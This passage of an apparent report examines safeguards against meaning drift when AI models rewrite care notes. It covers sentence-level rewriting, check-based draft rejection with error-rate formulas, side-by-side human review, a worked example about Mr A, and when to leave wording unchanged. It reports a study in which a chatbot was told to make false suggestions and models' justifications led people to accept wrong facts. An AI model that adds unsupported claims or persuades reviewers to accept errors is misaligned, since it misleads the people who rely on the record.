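The software can show the model the whole text for context but accept only one rewritten sentence at a time. Each rewritten sentence then has a known source sentence, which makes checking easier. This method prevents the model from dropping a sentence, merging two or moving a quotation elsewhere. The model can still change the content within a sentence, for example by adding an adjective or removing a hedge.

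Belem and colleagues found certainty distortion in their main tests, which used single sentences, so working one sentence at a time doesn't eliminate it. The rates for whole documents were lower, but the texts, tasks and scoring differed, so this doesn't show that rewriting whole documents is safer. A fair comparison would rewrite the same notes both sentence by sentence and as whole documents.

### Rejecting drafts that fail a check

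A program can also generate several drafts and keep one that passes an automatic check. How well this works depends on three rates. Let p be the share of drafts that have drifted, m the share of drifted drafts that the check misses, and f the share of good drafts that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted drafts that have drifted is then:

D = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 40 of every 100 drafts have drifted and the check wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones:

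| | Check misses 35% of drifted drafts | Check misses 1% of drifted drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted drafts accepted | 14 | 0.4 |
| Good drafts accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Share of accepted drafts that have drifted | 21% | 0.7% |
| Average number of drafts until one passes | 1.5 | 1.8 |

These inputs are illustrative. The miss rates resemble those of individual judges in Kaliutau's tests without and with his checklist, but he planted the errors in those tests and points out that such tests don't give the rates for real editing. The rate of wrong rejections is a guess. If the checklist rejected half of the good drafts, the second check would still let through only 1.3 percent, but a user would need 3.3 drafts on average. Wrong rejections therefore mainly waste time, while missed drift ends up in the record.

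Generating more drafts doesn't make an accepted draft more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain that repeated attempts can't lower the probability that a check approves a faulty answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts. In the notation used here, it is:

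S = (1 − D) × (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ)

Here a is the share of all drafts that the check accepts, 68 percent in the first column. The chance of getting a good, accepted rewrite is 54 percent with one draft and 77 percent with three, and it cannot exceed 79 percent however many drafts are made. Going from one draft to three also raises the chance of accepting a drifted rewrite from 14 to 20 percent, because the check is less likely to reject every draft.

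Some notes are also harder to rewrite than others. If drafts drift 10 percent of the time for half of the notes and 70 percent for the other half, the average is still 40 percent, and 21 percent of the first drafts that pass will have drifted. But among notes whose first three drafts failed, 45 percent of the fourth drafts that pass will have drifted, because most of those notes are hard to rewrite. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

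It is therefore better to stop after a few rejected rewrites and keep the original wording. In tests on computer programs, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero when the harm of a wrong answer outweighed the benefit of a right one.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent judges that each miss 35 percent of drifted drafts would together miss about 12 percent, which would lower the drifted share of accepted drafts from 21 to 9 percent. Real judges are far from independent, though. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test fooled at least six of eight model judges. Using different models can still help a little. In *MAMM-Refine* (2025), doing so raised the accuracy of choosing the more faithful of two summaries by 7.7 percent on one dataset and 3.2 percent on another.

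A program can also check a text as the model writes it and steer the model toward wording that the source supports. *PrefixNLI* (2025) reports that this raised the faithfulness of news summaries by 2.9 to 6.2 points. Belem and colleagues suggest rejecting drafts that change the source's certainty, but they did not test this idea.

### Showing each change beside its source

Automatic checks miss some drift, so a person should see every changed claim next to the original wording. Kaliutau recommends this for scientific editing. The person should also see a list of any source claims missing from the rewrite.

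*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check facts that an AI had apparently extracted from news articles. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. Each of the 162 participants saw either the full article, three relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of whether the extracted fact was correct.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments | Answers accepted |
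|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kinds of mistakes differed greatly. Judging by the averages, people accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation, compared with about 26 percent with the full article and 19 percent with the paragraphs. The prompt had asked the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. People did best with the full text when an answer drew on several parts of the article. A reviewer of a rewritten note should therefore see the source words first and be able to open the whole source.

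The evidence also has to be easy to see. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites studies in which people often didn't check sources shown only as links, and another in which people engaged more with evidence built into the display.

To measure how many errors review can stop, the second InkSync study had 35 people edit emails with a chatbot instructed to make false suggestions about half the time. Without help, people kept 23.4 percent of the false suggestions out of their emails. Warnings about new information and suggested web searches raised this to 43.5 percent, and a later audit brought the share prevented or detected to 73 percent. Comparing a rewrite with its source should be easier than searching the web, but Laban and colleagues did not test that.

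### The steps applied to Mr A's note

Suppose the original note also records something Mr A really said:

> Mr A sometimes skips lunch. His daughter visits on Sundays. When a neighbor offered him a lift to the clinic, he said, "I don't like to be a bother."

The software replaces his name, the day and the quotation with codes, and a model asked for a warmer version returns this:

> NAME1 often skips lunch. QUOTE1, he says. His devoted daughter visits on DAY1.

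Every code appears once, so the software restores the original words. The quotation is accurate but misleading, because it now seems to explain the missed lunches, when Mr A was talking about a lift. The rewrite also leaves out the neighbor's offer, and the placeholders did not cover "often" and "devoted".

Rewriting one sentence at a time would keep the quotation with the neighbor's offer. "Often" and "devoted" could still appear, and a claim check might miss either of them. If the software required separate edits, the reviewer would see these two changes:

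| Source | Suggested edit |
|---|---|
| sometimes skips lunch | often skips lunch |
| His daughter | His devoted daughter |

The first is easy to refuse, but the second is harder because a social worker who has met the daughter may think the word is true. The reviewer should ask whether the source supports it. If the social worker has seen the daughter's devotion, they can add what they saw as a new observation under their own name.

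### Costs, and when to keep the original wording

These methods can make a text less fluent. Sentences rewritten separately may open the same way or lack transitions, and placeholders can leave awkward grammar. Correcting a rewrite against its source can also make the result harder to read. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025), a simplified version that stayed closer to the source had a reading level of about grade 12.7, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary simplification.

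The trade-off can be avoided, though. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the most fluent systems in a contest to simplify medical abstracts were generally also highly factual. The best one scored higher on faithfulness than the experts' versions did on average. But people may stop checking text that is fluent and mostly accurate.

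Review also takes time. People took 33 seconds per claim when they had source paragraphs. At that rate, checking 20 changed claims would take 11 minutes, and checking three would take less than two. Asking for fewer edits therefore makes careful review more practical. Someone who doesn't have time to review the changes should keep the original.

It is also better to leave the wording alone when the exact words are evidence, as in a witness statement or a patient's own account. The same applies to a carefully hedged diagnosis, and to any note that nobody can check because the original recording or draft is gone. Changing one word in these texts could do harm, and there is little benefit in making their tone warmer.

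The original wording can also cause problems. A family that doesn't understand "dysphagia" may miss a warning about choking. The care team could keep the clinical sentence in the record and add a separate explanation for the family, labeled as a plain-language version. A reader who doubts a word in the explanation can then check the original.
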